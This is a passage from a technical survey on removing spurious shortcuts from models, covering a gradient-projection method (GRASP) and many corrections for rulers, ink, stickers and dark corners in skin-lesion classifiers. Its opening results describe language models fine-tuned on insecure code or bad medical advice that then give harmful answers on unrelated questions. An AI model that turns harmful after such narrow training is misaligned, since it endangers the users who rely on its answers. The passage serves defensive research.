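The method needs no label for the spurious attribute, but it assumes that the strongest direction of the update is the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove this under three assumptions. Every example pushes the spurious attribute in the same direction, the task spreads over many directions, and the spurious link surprises the pretrained model enough to produce large gradients. Let $\alpha$ be the average strength of the spurious push, $\mu$ the size of the average task push, and $k$ the number of directions over which the task spreads. With plenty of data, the match between the found and true directions (the product of their cosines for $u$ and $v$) is at least

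$$1 - \frac{2\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{k}}.$$

If the task push is a fifth as strong as the spurious one and spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If the task push is as strong as the spurious one and lies in one direction, the lower bound on the match is −1, which guarantees nothing. The strongest direction could then be the task direction, and GRASP would prevent the model from learning the task. A two-class image task, such as telling waterbirds from landbirds, might fall into this second case.

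#### Results on three language-model tasks

In the insecure-code experiment, the researchers wanted a 32-billion-parameter model to learn to write vulnerable code, which is itself undesirable, without becoming harmful elsewhere. The table gives percentages. The second column excludes incoherent answers, and the last shows how often the model wrote vulnerable code on 1,000 held-out prompts. The original model did so 39.9% of the time.

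| Training method | Harmful answers, coherent only | Harmful answers, all | Learned the code task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| Delete labeled directions from activations (CAFT-PCA) | 0.5 | not given | 84.8 |
| Project gradients, labeled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP eliminated the harmful answers in this test, and they didn't return with further training. When the method instead used a direction found from labeled answers, they returned after a second epoch. On the code task, GRASP nearly matched ordinary fine-tuning but needed three epochs instead of about two. At two epochs, it was 7.7 points behind.

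The second experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,049 conversations containing bad medical advice. GRASP reduced harmful answers on general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, and the score for following the training style stayed at 2.28 out of 5. Deleting the direction from activations during training left 1.3% of answers harmful but raised the style score to 2.85, so neither method was better on both measures. Deleting it only when the model answered reduced harmful answers to 0.3%, but it lowered the style score to 1.18 and made the model refuse 65 of 800 questions.

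In the third experiment, the same small model was fine-tuned on financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the documents leaning politically right. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP. The quality of the financial content was 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, both below the original model's 1.69.

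GRASP only partly solves the provider's problem. Every downstream team has to apply it, train a second time, and find new directions for its own dataset. It also preserves shortcuts that the encoder learned in pretraining. If a CLIP embedding already has a strong background component, GRASP would leave it in place, and a new classifier could use it. An obvious next experiment is to delete the background direction first and then constrain the gradients so that fine-tuning can't rebuild it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested only language models and didn't try this combination.

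## Rulers, color patches and skin markings in skin-lesion classifiers

Classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless moles are usually trained on dermoscopy images. These are photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier that a doctor usually presses against the skin. Much of the research uses the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, which pools images from clinics in several countries. The photographs often show rulers, color patches or skin markings as well as the lesion, and the presence of some of these depends on what the doctor suspected.

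### How artifacts come to track the diagnosis

Rulers correlate with malignancy because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, as Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *CAMEO*. Ink markings can also correlate with malignancy. Doctors use ink to mark a lesion's location, and *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* raises the possibility that they outline more suspicious lesions more often.

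Color patches, the round stickers beside some moles in ISIC images, are instead associated with benign lesions. Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations Are Useful*, found them in nearly half of the benign images in their ISIC data and in none of the malignant ones. This would happen if a clinic that used stickers contributed mostly benign moles.

Dark corners come from the dermatoscope's round lens. Their shape varies between devices, so they can reveal which clinic took the picture. In a set with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) found dark corners in 2,062 melanoma images, and their figures imply only 569 images of other lesions had them.

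Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found dark corners in 9,187 of the 25,331 ISIC 2019 images (36%), ruler marks in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). They don't break these counts down by diagnosis, so the counts don't show how strongly each artifact predicts cancer.

In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labeled seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The artifacts were dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. The Atlas images had no patches or gel borders. Each artifact correlated modestly with malignancy.

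They offer two explanations for how weak correlations could still mislead a network. The first is that the network may add up many small cues. For example, if 20% of lesions are malignant and each of four independent artifacts multiplies the odds of malignancy by 1.5, an image with all four has about five times the usual odds, or a 56% probability of malignancy. The second, which they find more likely, is that the main cues are differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. Labeling rulers and ink wouldn't help much with those differences.

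### Surgical ink and false alarms

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. They compared images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas without ink, with gentian violet surgical ink beside the lesion, and with the ink cropped out. Sensitivity is the percentage of melanomas the network flagged, and specificity is the percentage of moles it correctly left unflagged.

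| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7 | 84.1 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100 | 45.8 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100 | 97.2 | 0.993 |

With ink markings, false alarms rose from 17 to 58 of the 107 moles. Ink is the likely cause because the lesions were the same. Sensitivity also rose, but the increase means little because it comes from a single melanoma.

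The AUROC fell much less than specificity because ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, which preserved much of their ranking. In a clinic where doctors mark only some lesions, a marked mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma, which could lower the AUROC further.

Cropped images also produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked originals (3 against 17), so cropping must have done more than remove ink. It may have removed other background cues, or helped by making the lesion larger in the frame.

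### Classifiers trained without the lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained a network on images with the lesion hidden. They hid it in stages, first blacking out the lesion but keeping its outline, then covering it with a black box, then enlarging the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299-by-299 image. This last box hides about 70% of the pixels and most clues to the lesion's size.

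The 2020 study repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the corresponding pixels of the average training image. This table combines the results as AUROC percentages.

| What the network saw | ISIC | ISIC, background replaced | ISIC to Atlas | ISIC to Atlas, background replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 86.3 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 77.1 |
| Lesion blacked out | 77.3 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
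| Black box | 77.1 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| Large black box | 71.1 | 59.8 | 71.5 | 64.1 |

"ISIC to Atlas" means that the network was trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas. With the large box, the network still scored above 71% on both test sets. A control with all-black images scored 50%, as expected. Replacing the background lowered the large-box score on ISIC by 11.3 points, so much of the signal came from the skin and artifacts around the box. The remaining score of 59.8% may come partly from the box itself, because lesions larger than 250 pixels get a larger box.

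Bissoto and colleagues call the 2019 result shocking because 157 German dermatologists averaged 67% in a separate study. However, those dermatologists judged 100 different images and lacked the information they would have about a real patient. The Atlas is also unusually easy in places, since a standard seven-point checklist scores 91.7% on it.

A bigger limitation is that the networks were both trained and tested on the covered images. The experiment therefore shows that the background contains enough information to predict the diagnosis, but not that a network trained on whole images relies on it. Winkler and colleagues' ink test does show reliance, but only on ink. Some of the background signal may also be legitimate, since the surrounding skin can show sun damage.

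### Cropping, masking and painting over artifacts

Cropping worked well on Winkler and colleagues' marked images, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, point out that an experienced dermatologist has to do the cropping to avoid losing important information. Cropping also can't remove ink on the lesion.

Segmentation goes further and keeps only the lesion, using an outline drawn by a person or a second network. Artifacts can confuse the segmentation network, and a slightly wrong outline can change the lesion's border, which doctors use for diagnosis. *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) found that masks preserving the lesion's shape didn't improve accuracy over classifiers trained without clinically meaningful information. The segmentation was partial or missing for a few images.

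Inpainting fills in the artifact with pixels estimated from its surroundings. Pewton and colleagues tested it on dark corners. They trained a network on 6,126 images without dark corners, with a tenth held out for validation, and tested it on 4,124 images that had them. They compared inpainting with adding artificial dark corners to the training images of both classes, so that the corners no longer predict the class. The figures below are for the images with the largest corners, 423 melanomas and 423 other lesions.

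| Training images | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unaltered | 99 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Clean | Inpainted | 72 | 50 | 0.68 |
| With realistic artificial corners | Unaltered | 39 | 80 | 0.63 |
| With hard-edged artificial corners | Inpainted | 65 | 62 | 0.71 |

The clean network called almost every image with large corners a melanoma. The network trained with realistic corners had a sensitivity of 85% for small corners, 75% for medium ones and 39% for large ones, while its specificity rose from 35% to 80%. It seems to treat large corners as evidence against melanoma, which doesn't fit well with Pewton and colleagues' conclusion that it learned to ignore corners. The images with large corners could also differ in other ways, such as the clinic they came from.

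Dark corners also don't explain most of the drop in performance. The clean network's AUROC was 0.88 on its own validation images, which had no dark corners, but only 0.65 on test images where the dark area covered less than 1% of the picture. Something else about those images must have changed, which is consistent with hidden differences between sources mattering more than visible artifacts.

### Unlearning markings and rulers during training

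Adversarial unlearning changes what the encoder learns from the images without altering the images. It adds a second classifier, called the bias head, that learns to detect the artifact from the embedding. Training then pushes the encoder toward embeddings that make the bias head fail but still support the diagnosis.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested three versions. Learning Not to Learn (LNTL) trains the bias head normally but reverses the sign of its gradient before it reaches the encoder. If $L_d$ is the loss for the diagnosis and $L_b$ the loss of the bias head, the encoder minimizes roughly

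$$L_d - \mu L_b,$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the unlearning. LNTL also has a term that pushes the bias head's predictions toward uncertainty.

Turning a Blind Eye (TABE) alternates between training the bias head and training the encoder to confuse it. With $n$ possible values of the artifact label and predicted probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the confusion loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\log p_k.$$

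If the bias head gives a 90% probability that a ruler is present, the confusion loss is 1.20. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the probability is 50%, so training pushes the encoder toward features from which the head can only guess whether there is a ruler. The third version, CLGR, combines the confusion loss with gradient reversal.

In all three, the bias head is a single linear layer. Like LEACE, unlearning therefore targets only linearly decodable information about the bias and can miss nonlinear traces, but it lacks LEACE's guarantee that the linear information will be removed.

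#### Results on marked lesions and lesions with rulers

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained on 35,574 ISIC images but exaggerated the shortcut first. They removed every benign image with ink and duplicated the malignant ones 20 times with small alterations, so every inked image was malignant. They did the same for rulers in a separate training set, using 18 duplicates. They tested on Winkler and colleagues' 130 lesions, with and without ink, and on the same lesions with digitally added rulers. The figures are AUROCs averaged over six runs.

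| Method | Ink experiment: plain | Ink experiment: marked | Ruler experiment: plain | Ruler experiment: with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| LNTL | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| TABE | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| CLGR | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The best method for each artifact recovered about 60% of the performance lost to ink and 75% of that lost to rulers, without meaningfully reducing performance on plain images. LNTL was best for ink and worst for rulers, so success on one artifact doesn't show that a method will work on another. Results varied by about 0.02 between runs, which makes LNTL and CLGR hard to tell apart on ink.

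These conditions are favorable because the network needed to unlearn only one shortcut, which was much stronger than the correlations in the real data, and the test lesions were easy to classify without artifacts.

#### Unlearning the camera

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also applied unlearning to the original ISIC data, without duplicates. In one experiment, the bias head predicted the imaging instrument, with image dimensions as a stand-in because ISIC had confirmed that they were linked to the clinic of origin. In another, it predicted whether the image contained a ruler. The table shows AUROCs for one architecture, ResNeXt-101. Clinical images are ordinary photographs, which none of the networks saw in training.

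| Test set | Ordinary training | Instrument unlearned (TABE) | Rulers unlearned (CLGR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| Atlas, clinical | 0.616 | 0.674 | 0.610 |
| Asan, clinical | 0.768 | 0.857 | 0.760 |
| MClass, dermoscopic | 0.853 | 0.908 | 0.886 |
| MClass, clinical | 0.744 | 0.768 | 0.882 |

Unlearning the instrument helped on four of the five sets. Unlearning rulers made little or no difference on three and helped on the two MClass sets, which have only 20 malignant lesions each. Small differences are unreliable because two separately reported results for LNTL on this architecture differ by up to 0.028. The published comparison also compares the ruler result with the baseline of a different architecture, EfficientNet-B3, whose AUROC on Asan was 0.477. This makes unlearning rulers appear to add 0.28 on Asan, when it slightly lowered the AUROC relative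 to the baseline of the same architecture.

Unlearning the instrument with TABE lowered ResNet-101's AUROC on all five sets. Still, the gains with other architectures fit Bissoto and colleagues' suspicion that subtle differences in image acquisition mislead networks more than visible artifacts do.

#### Why unlearning seven artifacts at once disappointed

The 2020 study used LNTL with seven bias heads, one for each labeled artifact. To test it, Bissoto and colleagues built "trap sets", which amplify the link between artifacts and diagnosis in the training images and reverse it in the test images. For example, if 80% of malignant and 20% of benign training images have a ruler, the test set might have rulers in 20% of malignant and 80% of benign images. A classifier that relied only on the ruler would be right 80% of the time in training and 20% in the test.

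They concluded that the debiasing methods of the time weren't ready to solve the problem for skin lesions. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that the debiased models did perform better on the Atlas's clinical photographs. They also object that the heads were never tested separately, so one harmful head or a conflict between heads could have spoiled the result. Their own experiments give this objection some support, because combining an instrument head with artifact heads worked less well overall than using the instrument head alone.

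The negative result could also have a simpler explanation, which is that most of the bias comes from equipment. Unlearning seven visible artifacts would then leave most of the bias in place, no matter how well each head works.

### Penalizing explanations that fall on color patches

Rieger and colleagues used explanations to tell the network which pixels to disregard. Their method measures how much a region of the image contributes to the output, and adds that contribution to the training loss:

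$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_i |c_i|,$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of the patch in image $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If a patch adds 1.2 to the score for "benign" and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.6. The network can lower its loss by taking its evidence from the lesion instead. Rieger and colleagues located the patches by their color, which is much easier than locating a faint pen mark.

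A classifier that relies on patches can do serious harm. Pewton and colleagues describe an experiment by Nauta and colleagues, who trained a classifier on data in which only benign images had patches. Pasting patches onto malignant images then led to many more misdiagnoses.

This kind of penalty works only on regions that someone has marked. If the clinic that used the stickers also had distinctive lighting, the network could use the lighting to recognize that clinic's mostly benign images, and the penalty wouldn't discourage that.

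#### Published masks for ISIC images

The masks from Wegley and colleagues make such penalties easier to apply to ink, rulers and dark corners, because they show which pixels each artifact covers. Annotators traced the ink by hand, and three reviewers checked the tracings. The ChimeraNet network produced the hair and ruler masks. In an earlier evaluation on a similar dataset, its masks scored 0.65 for overlap with the reference masks, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. Two 100-pixel masks with that score would share about 79 pixels.

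Wegley and colleagues write in one place that annotators corrected these masks where necessary, and in another that the masks were generated automatically, so it's unclear how much they were checked. Each image has a single mask file for both hair and rulers, so anyone who wants to penalize reliance on rulers alone would first have to separate the two.

### Suppressing the ruler in attribution-guided training

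Attia and Mukherjee's method, CAMEO, uses a classifier's own explanations to find the lesion, so nobody needs to mark the artifacts. They used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 dermoscopy images, for the task of telling melanoma from everything else.

1. Train a classifier and compute which pixels contributed most to its output for each training image.
2. Set these contributions to zero in the upper right of the image (the top 30% of its height and right 40% of its width), where HAM10000 images often show a ruler.
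3. Keep the strongest 40% of the remaining map, clean up its edges, and treat it as the lesion.
4. Repaint everything else with synthetic skin in a range of tones, then train a new classifier on the original and repainted images together.

The second step matters because the explanation method picks up a ruler's sharp edges. Without this step, the method could mark the ruler as part of the lesion, and the ruler would remain in the repainted image.

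The new classifier was 83.6% accurate on ordinary test images and the original was 84.8% accurate, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When Attia and Mukherjee changed only the skin tone around a lesion, the original classifier changed its answer in 19.8% of cases and the new one in 5.4%. On images with replaced backgrounds, accuracy averaged over five training runs was 74.5% for the original and 81.5% for the new classifier.

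The explanations don't seem to cause this gain. Repainting with random textures that didn't look like skin worked equally well (81.6% against 81.0% for CAMEO in a single run), which suggests the benefit comes from varying the background. The variation has to be realistic or rich enough, though. An earlier version that filled the background with one flat color reached only 56.4% accuracy on replaced backgrounds. The lesion masks were also less accurate than those from a simple brightness threshold, with an average overlap of 0.43 against 0.55.

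Adversarial unlearning did worse than repainting here. A version designed to remove the brightness of the image border scored 73.4% on replaced backgrounds, significantly below CAMEO.

Suppressing the ruler improved the masks, but Attia and Mukherjee evaluated changes in skin tone and background and did not compare images with and without rulers, so whether the final classifier relies less on rulers is unknown. The method adds repainted copies to the original images instead of replacing them, so half or more of the images a user might expect to be repaired are still originals, with any rulers intact. The fixed zone is also specific to HAM10000, and other collections have rulers in other places.

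### Labels and retraining

The corrections differ in who has to label what, and in whether an existing classifier can stay in use.

| Correction | Labels or masks | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Expert judgment for each image, including new ones | None |
| Segmentation | Lesion outlines, by hand or from a segmentation network | New classifier on masked images |
| Inpainting | Artifact location in each image, including new ones | None |
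| Artificial artifacts in training | Images known to be free of the artifact | New classifier |
| Adversarial unlearning | Artifact or instrument label for each training image | Encoder and classifier together |
| Explanation penalty | Artifact mask for the affected training images | Classifier trained with the penalty |
| CAMEO | Diagnoses, plus a ruler zone chosen for the dataset | Two classifiers, one of them to produce the masks |

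Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei found surgical ink by its color and checked the results by hand, but labeled all the rulers manually. They say that untrained people can usually spot both quickly. Labeling the instruments took almost no effort because they used the image dimensions, though this may not work in other archives.

Cropping and inpainting work with a frozen shared encoder because they change only its input. Unlearning changes the encoder's weights, so a hospital that applied it would have its own version of the encoder and would have to repeat the unlearning whenever the provider released a new one. Editing the internal representation of a trained model avoids most of that retraining, but it requires a reliable estimate of the artifact's direction.

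## Removing artifact directions inside skin-lesion models

Researchers usually estimate an artifact's direction inside a trained network with a concept activation vector (CAV). Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to test whether a classifier is sensitive to a concept a person can name. To build one for stickers, an engineer runs skin photographs with and without a sticker through the network and records one layer's activations, the list of numbers the layer outputs for each image. In that activation space, the CAV points from the images without stickers toward those with them. Each image needs only a yes-or-no label, so nobody has to outline the sticker's pixels. A CAV can also represent an artifact that has no outline, such as a color cast from the camera.

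If the CAV comes from the last layer of a shared encoder, it is a spurious direction in the embedding. But the skin-lesion experiments mostly use CAVs from inside a single classifier.

### Classifier weights and the direction an artifact adds

The traditional method fits a linear classifier, often a support vector machine (SVM), to tell the two sets of images apart and uses its weights as the CAV. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that these weights, like those that INLP deletes, can point well away from the direction in which the artifact moves the activations. The weights have to respond to the artifact and also cancel other variation between images, and the cancelling tilts them away from the artifact's direction.

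Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and a sticker adds 1 to the first and nothing to the second, so its true direction is (1, 0). Lighting also varies between photographs, and it tends to raise one number when it lowers the other. Let the covariance of the activations within each set of images be

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best linear classifier for stickers has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(1,0)^T$, which points along (0.6, 0.5). Its second weight cancels the effect of lighting. This vector is 40 degrees from the sticker's direction, (1, 0), so if an engineer projects it out, the sticker still moves the activations by (0.41, −0.49), which is 64% as long as the original shift.

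Pahde and colleagues reverse the regression. Instead of predicting the label $t$ (1 with the artifact, 0 without) from the activations $a$, they predict each activation from the label:

$$h = \frac{\text{Cov}(a,t)}{\text{Var}(t)} = m_1 - m_0,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average activations with and without the artifact. This pattern-based CAV is (1, 0) in the example, since the lighting averages out. It is the same direction as the covariance $c$ that LEACE maps to zero.

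The classifier's weights also depend on units. If the first number were 1,000 times larger in every image, the weights would point almost entirely along the second number, while the pattern-based CAV would still point along the first.

A misaligned CAV can also mislead an audit. The TCAV score is the share of images with the artifact for which a small step along the CAV raises the model's output for a class, so 0.5 means no consistent effect. If a model's output is just the second number, which stickers don't affect, a step along the misaligned CAV (0.6, 0.5) still raises the output for every image. The score is then 1, and the model appears to depend on stickers. A step along the true sticker direction, (1, 0), wouldn't change the output.

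Pahde and colleagues measured alignment by adding an artifact to images and comparing each CAV with the resulting change in activations. They did this for timestamps on ISIC images, brightness on hand X-rays and body parts on synthetic birds. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, the pattern-based CAV matched the change better than the SVM's weights did. The SVM's weights were better at separating images with the artifact from images without it. The SVM is therefore the better choice for detecting an artifact, and the pattern is better for removing it.

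### Adding the direction or projecting it out

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) proposed two corrections that use a CAV, together called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The first step is to find the images with an artifact. A tool computes a heatmap of the evidence for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps, and a person then judges the groups that stand apart.

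Looking for unusual activations is less reliable. Anders and colleagues added a small gray square to a quarter of the airplane photos in a training set, and a detector that looked for outliers among the activations did barely better than chance (AUC just above 0.5). The same detector found the squares perfectly when they were on photos of other objects mislabeled as airplanes. An artifact is much harder to spot when it accompanies real evidence for the class. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) searches in two ways, by grouping images with similar evidence and by comparing the relevance scores of the network's internal units. One group it found consisted of samples with pacemakers.

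Let $v$ be the CAV, scaled to length one, and $z$ a reference activation. Both ClArC corrections use the map

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^T(a - z),$$

which gives every activation the same component along $v$ as the reference and leaves the rest unchanged.

1. Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) sets $z$ to the average activation of images with the artifact. It applies the map to training images of all classes while the layers above continue training, so the artifact stops predicting any one class. The layers below stay frozen, because otherwise $v$ would no longer match the artifact.
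2. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) sets $z$ to the average activation of images without the artifact and applies the map to every image at test time. It needs no further training.

For example, let $v = (1, 0)$, and let the first coordinate of the activation average 0.9 for images with stickers and 0.1 for images without. A-ClArC changes the activation for a melanoma without a sticker from (0, −0.5) to (0.9, −0.5). P-ClArC changes the activation for a mole with a sticker from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.3).

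P-ClArC assumes that everything the network represents other than the artifact is orthogonal to $v$. Images without the artifact would then vary little along $v$, so the projection would hardly change them.

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on the colored stickers in ISIC 2019. Their VGG-16 classifier was 82.15% accurate on held-out images. Adding the sticker's CAV to the activations of layer 10 cut the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. The direction therefore strongly shifted predictions toward a harmless mole. Doing the same at layer 4 cut the probability of the correct diagnosis to 0.30, and P-ClArC brought it back to 0.96.

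The recovery is weak evidence that the projection removes stickers. The attack added the same vector that the projection deletes, so the projection was almost certain to undo it. The images also came from the training set. The heatmaps for real stickers are more informative. After projection at layer 10, the model used the sticker less and the mole more. At layer 4, some moles lost influence too. At the input layer, the vector didn't capture the sticker at all, and adding it lowered the probability of both the correct diagnosis and "mole". Whether the edit works can therefore depend on the layer.

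### Penalizing the output's gradient

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, object that A-ClArC and P-ClArC change the activations for all classes alike and that A-ClArC reduces the model's reliance on the artifact only indirectly. Their method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), fine-tunes the layers above the CAV with an extra loss:

$$L_{RR} = \bigl(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\bigr)^2,$$

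where $f(a)$ is the model's output as a function of the activations. The gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in $a$, so the loss is zero when a small step along $v$ has no effect.

If only one linear layer follows the activations, with weights $w$, the gradient is $w$ and the RR-ClArC loss is $(w\cdot v)^2$. Training then pushes $w$ toward a right angle with $v$. P-ClArC has the same effect, since projecting $v$ out of the activations is equivalent to projecting it out of $w$. But under RR-ClArC, the remaining weights can adjust to use other evidence more.

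With several classes, the loss uses $m\cdot f(a)$, a sum of the class outputs weighted by a vector $m$. Setting every entry of $m$ to 1 can hide the model's dependence on an artifact. If a sticker raises the output for "mole" by 2 and lowers the output for "melanoma" by 2, the sum doesn't change and the loss is zero. With weights of +1 and −1, the sum changes by 4 and the loss is 16. Dreyer and colleagues therefore choose the signs at random for each image. They can also correct a single class by giving it a weight of 1 and the rest 0. In an ImageNet test with artificial timestamps on photos of tench, a type of fish, A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered accuracy on classes such as digital clocks, for which similar features are useful, but RR-ClArC limited to the tench class didn't.

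For the skin-lesion test, they hid a message in the lowest bits of the pixels in images from one ISIC 2019 class. The change is nearly invisible, but a network can learn it as a shortcut. They then hid the message in every test image. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Correction | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, attacked | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, attacked |
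|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 34.9 | 81.8 | 56.8 | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| A-ClArC | 75.2 | 49.5 | 77.1 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 72.8 |
| P-ClArC | 75.1 | 49.0 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 19.7 | 29.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3 | 57.0 | 78.5 | 71.2 | 78.7 | 75.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on attacked images in all three networks. Dreyer and colleagues write that it doesn't significantly hurt accuracy on clean images, but here it lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 to 5.5 points. P-ClArC lowered EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7%. The CAVs were pattern-based, so the traditional way of computing them didn't cause this drop.

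Fine-tuning VGG-16 with the gradient penalty took about 20% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty on the input pixels took 73% longer. It also did worse here, because when an artifact covers the whole image, there is no specific region to penalize.

#### Timestamps, stickers and rulers

Pahde and colleagues also tested RR-ClArC on two artifacts more realistic than a hidden message: the real stickers and an artificial timestamp added to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. The timestamp results depended heavily on the CAV. When every test image had a timestamp, ResNet-18's accuracy was 54% without correction, 59% with a CAV from an SVM and 73% with a pattern-based one. However, the pattern-based correction lowered clean accuracy from 84% to 76%, a larger drop than with the SVM's direction. On EfficientNet-B0, it raised accuracy with timestamps from 55% to 61% and lowered clean accuracy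 by one point, while the SVM's direction didn't help.

The stickers were a smaller problem, and correcting for them helped less. Pasting them onto every test image lowered accuracy by about five points on both networks. After correction with a pattern-based CAV, accuracy on these images stayed at 79% for ResNet-18 and fell from 82% to 79% for EfficientNet-B0. On VGG-16, the correction reduced the share of the evidence on the sticker from 51% to 31%. With the SVM's direction, it fell only to 46%. Pahde and colleagues caution that the automatic masks they used to cut out the stickers are error-prone.

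The results for rulers and skin markers are VGG-16 heatmaps from before and after correction. Pattern-based correction shifted the highlighted area from the artifact to the mole, while SVM-based correction had little effect. The heatmaps don't show whether the model became more accurate at diagnosing lesions beside a ruler, so they are weaker evidence than the timestamp results.

### What projection does to lesions without artifacts

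The collapse of EfficientNet-B0 under P-ClArC suggests that the artifact's direction also carries information about the lesion. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested this for three artifacts in ISIC 2019: stickers, skin markers and reflections of a bright lamp.

They fitted each CAV in two ways. In one, they used the dataset's artifact images and a sample of images without the artifact. In the other, they cut artifacts out of real photographs, pasted them onto clean ones, and compared each image with and without the artifact. The table gives the cosine similarity between each pattern-based CAV and the change in activations when the artifact is pasted onto an image.

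| Network | Reflection: pairs | Reflection: dataset | Sticker: pairs | Sticker: dataset | Marker: pairs | Marker: dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.45 | −0.08 | 0.44 | −0.01 |

On EfficientNet-B0, the sticker and marker CAVs from the dataset were unrelated to the artifacts. One likely reason is that the images with stickers show moles, so the CAV partly points toward moles. Chest tubes caused the same problem for LEACE. Pairs of images with and without a pasted artifact avoid it because both images show the same lesion. The comparison somewhat favors the pairs, since the test also used pasted artifacts.

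Even the better CAVs overlapped with medical features. P-ClArC assumes that images without reflections all have about the same component along the reflection CAV. In ResNet-18, these components varied widely, and lesions with pale skin or white patches had some of the highest values. These features could matter for the diagnosis.

P-ClArC can distort the activation of a lesion that has no reflection. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first representing a reflection and the second representing white patches in the lesion. If the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and the average clean activation is (0, 0.2), P-ClArC changes the activation of a lesion with white patches and no reflection from (0, 1) to (−0.38, 0.49). The patch signal falls by about half, and the reflection value becomes negative.

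Bareeva and colleagues built an extreme case with synthetic images of two classes of birds. They put a green box in a third of the first class's training images and relabeled those images as the second class. The ResNet-18 model's CAV for the green box overlapped with the features of birds that actually belonged to the second class. P-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 100% but cut accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%.

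### Projecting only when a condition is met

Bareeva and colleagues' remedy, Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), first decides which artifacts to remove from an image. If the condition selects none, the activation stays as it is. Otherwise, the CAVs of the selected artifacts become the columns of a matrix $V$, and

$$a' = a - V(V^TV)^{-1}V^T(a - z),$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images with none of those artifacts. Apart from the shift to $z$, this is the projection that Chuang and colleagues built from text prompts.

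They tested two conditions and their combination.

- The class condition removes an artifact only if the network predicts a diagnosis linked to it. They linked stickers to moles, reflections to benign keratosis (a harmless scaly growth) and skin markers to both.
- The artifact condition removes an artifact only if a linear SVM detects it in the activations. The detectors were 91.8% to 100% accurate on held-out ISIC images.

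The network has to process the image once to check the condition, then repeat its last layers if the condition holds.

The table shows percent accuracy on clean images, images with real artifacts, and a test set with a reflection pasted onto every image.

| Network | Correction | Clean | Real artifacts | Pasted reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 83.3 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-18 | P-ClArC | 61.0 | 80.4 | 45.1 |
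| ResNet-18 | Class condition | 83.3 | 80.4 | 59.5 |
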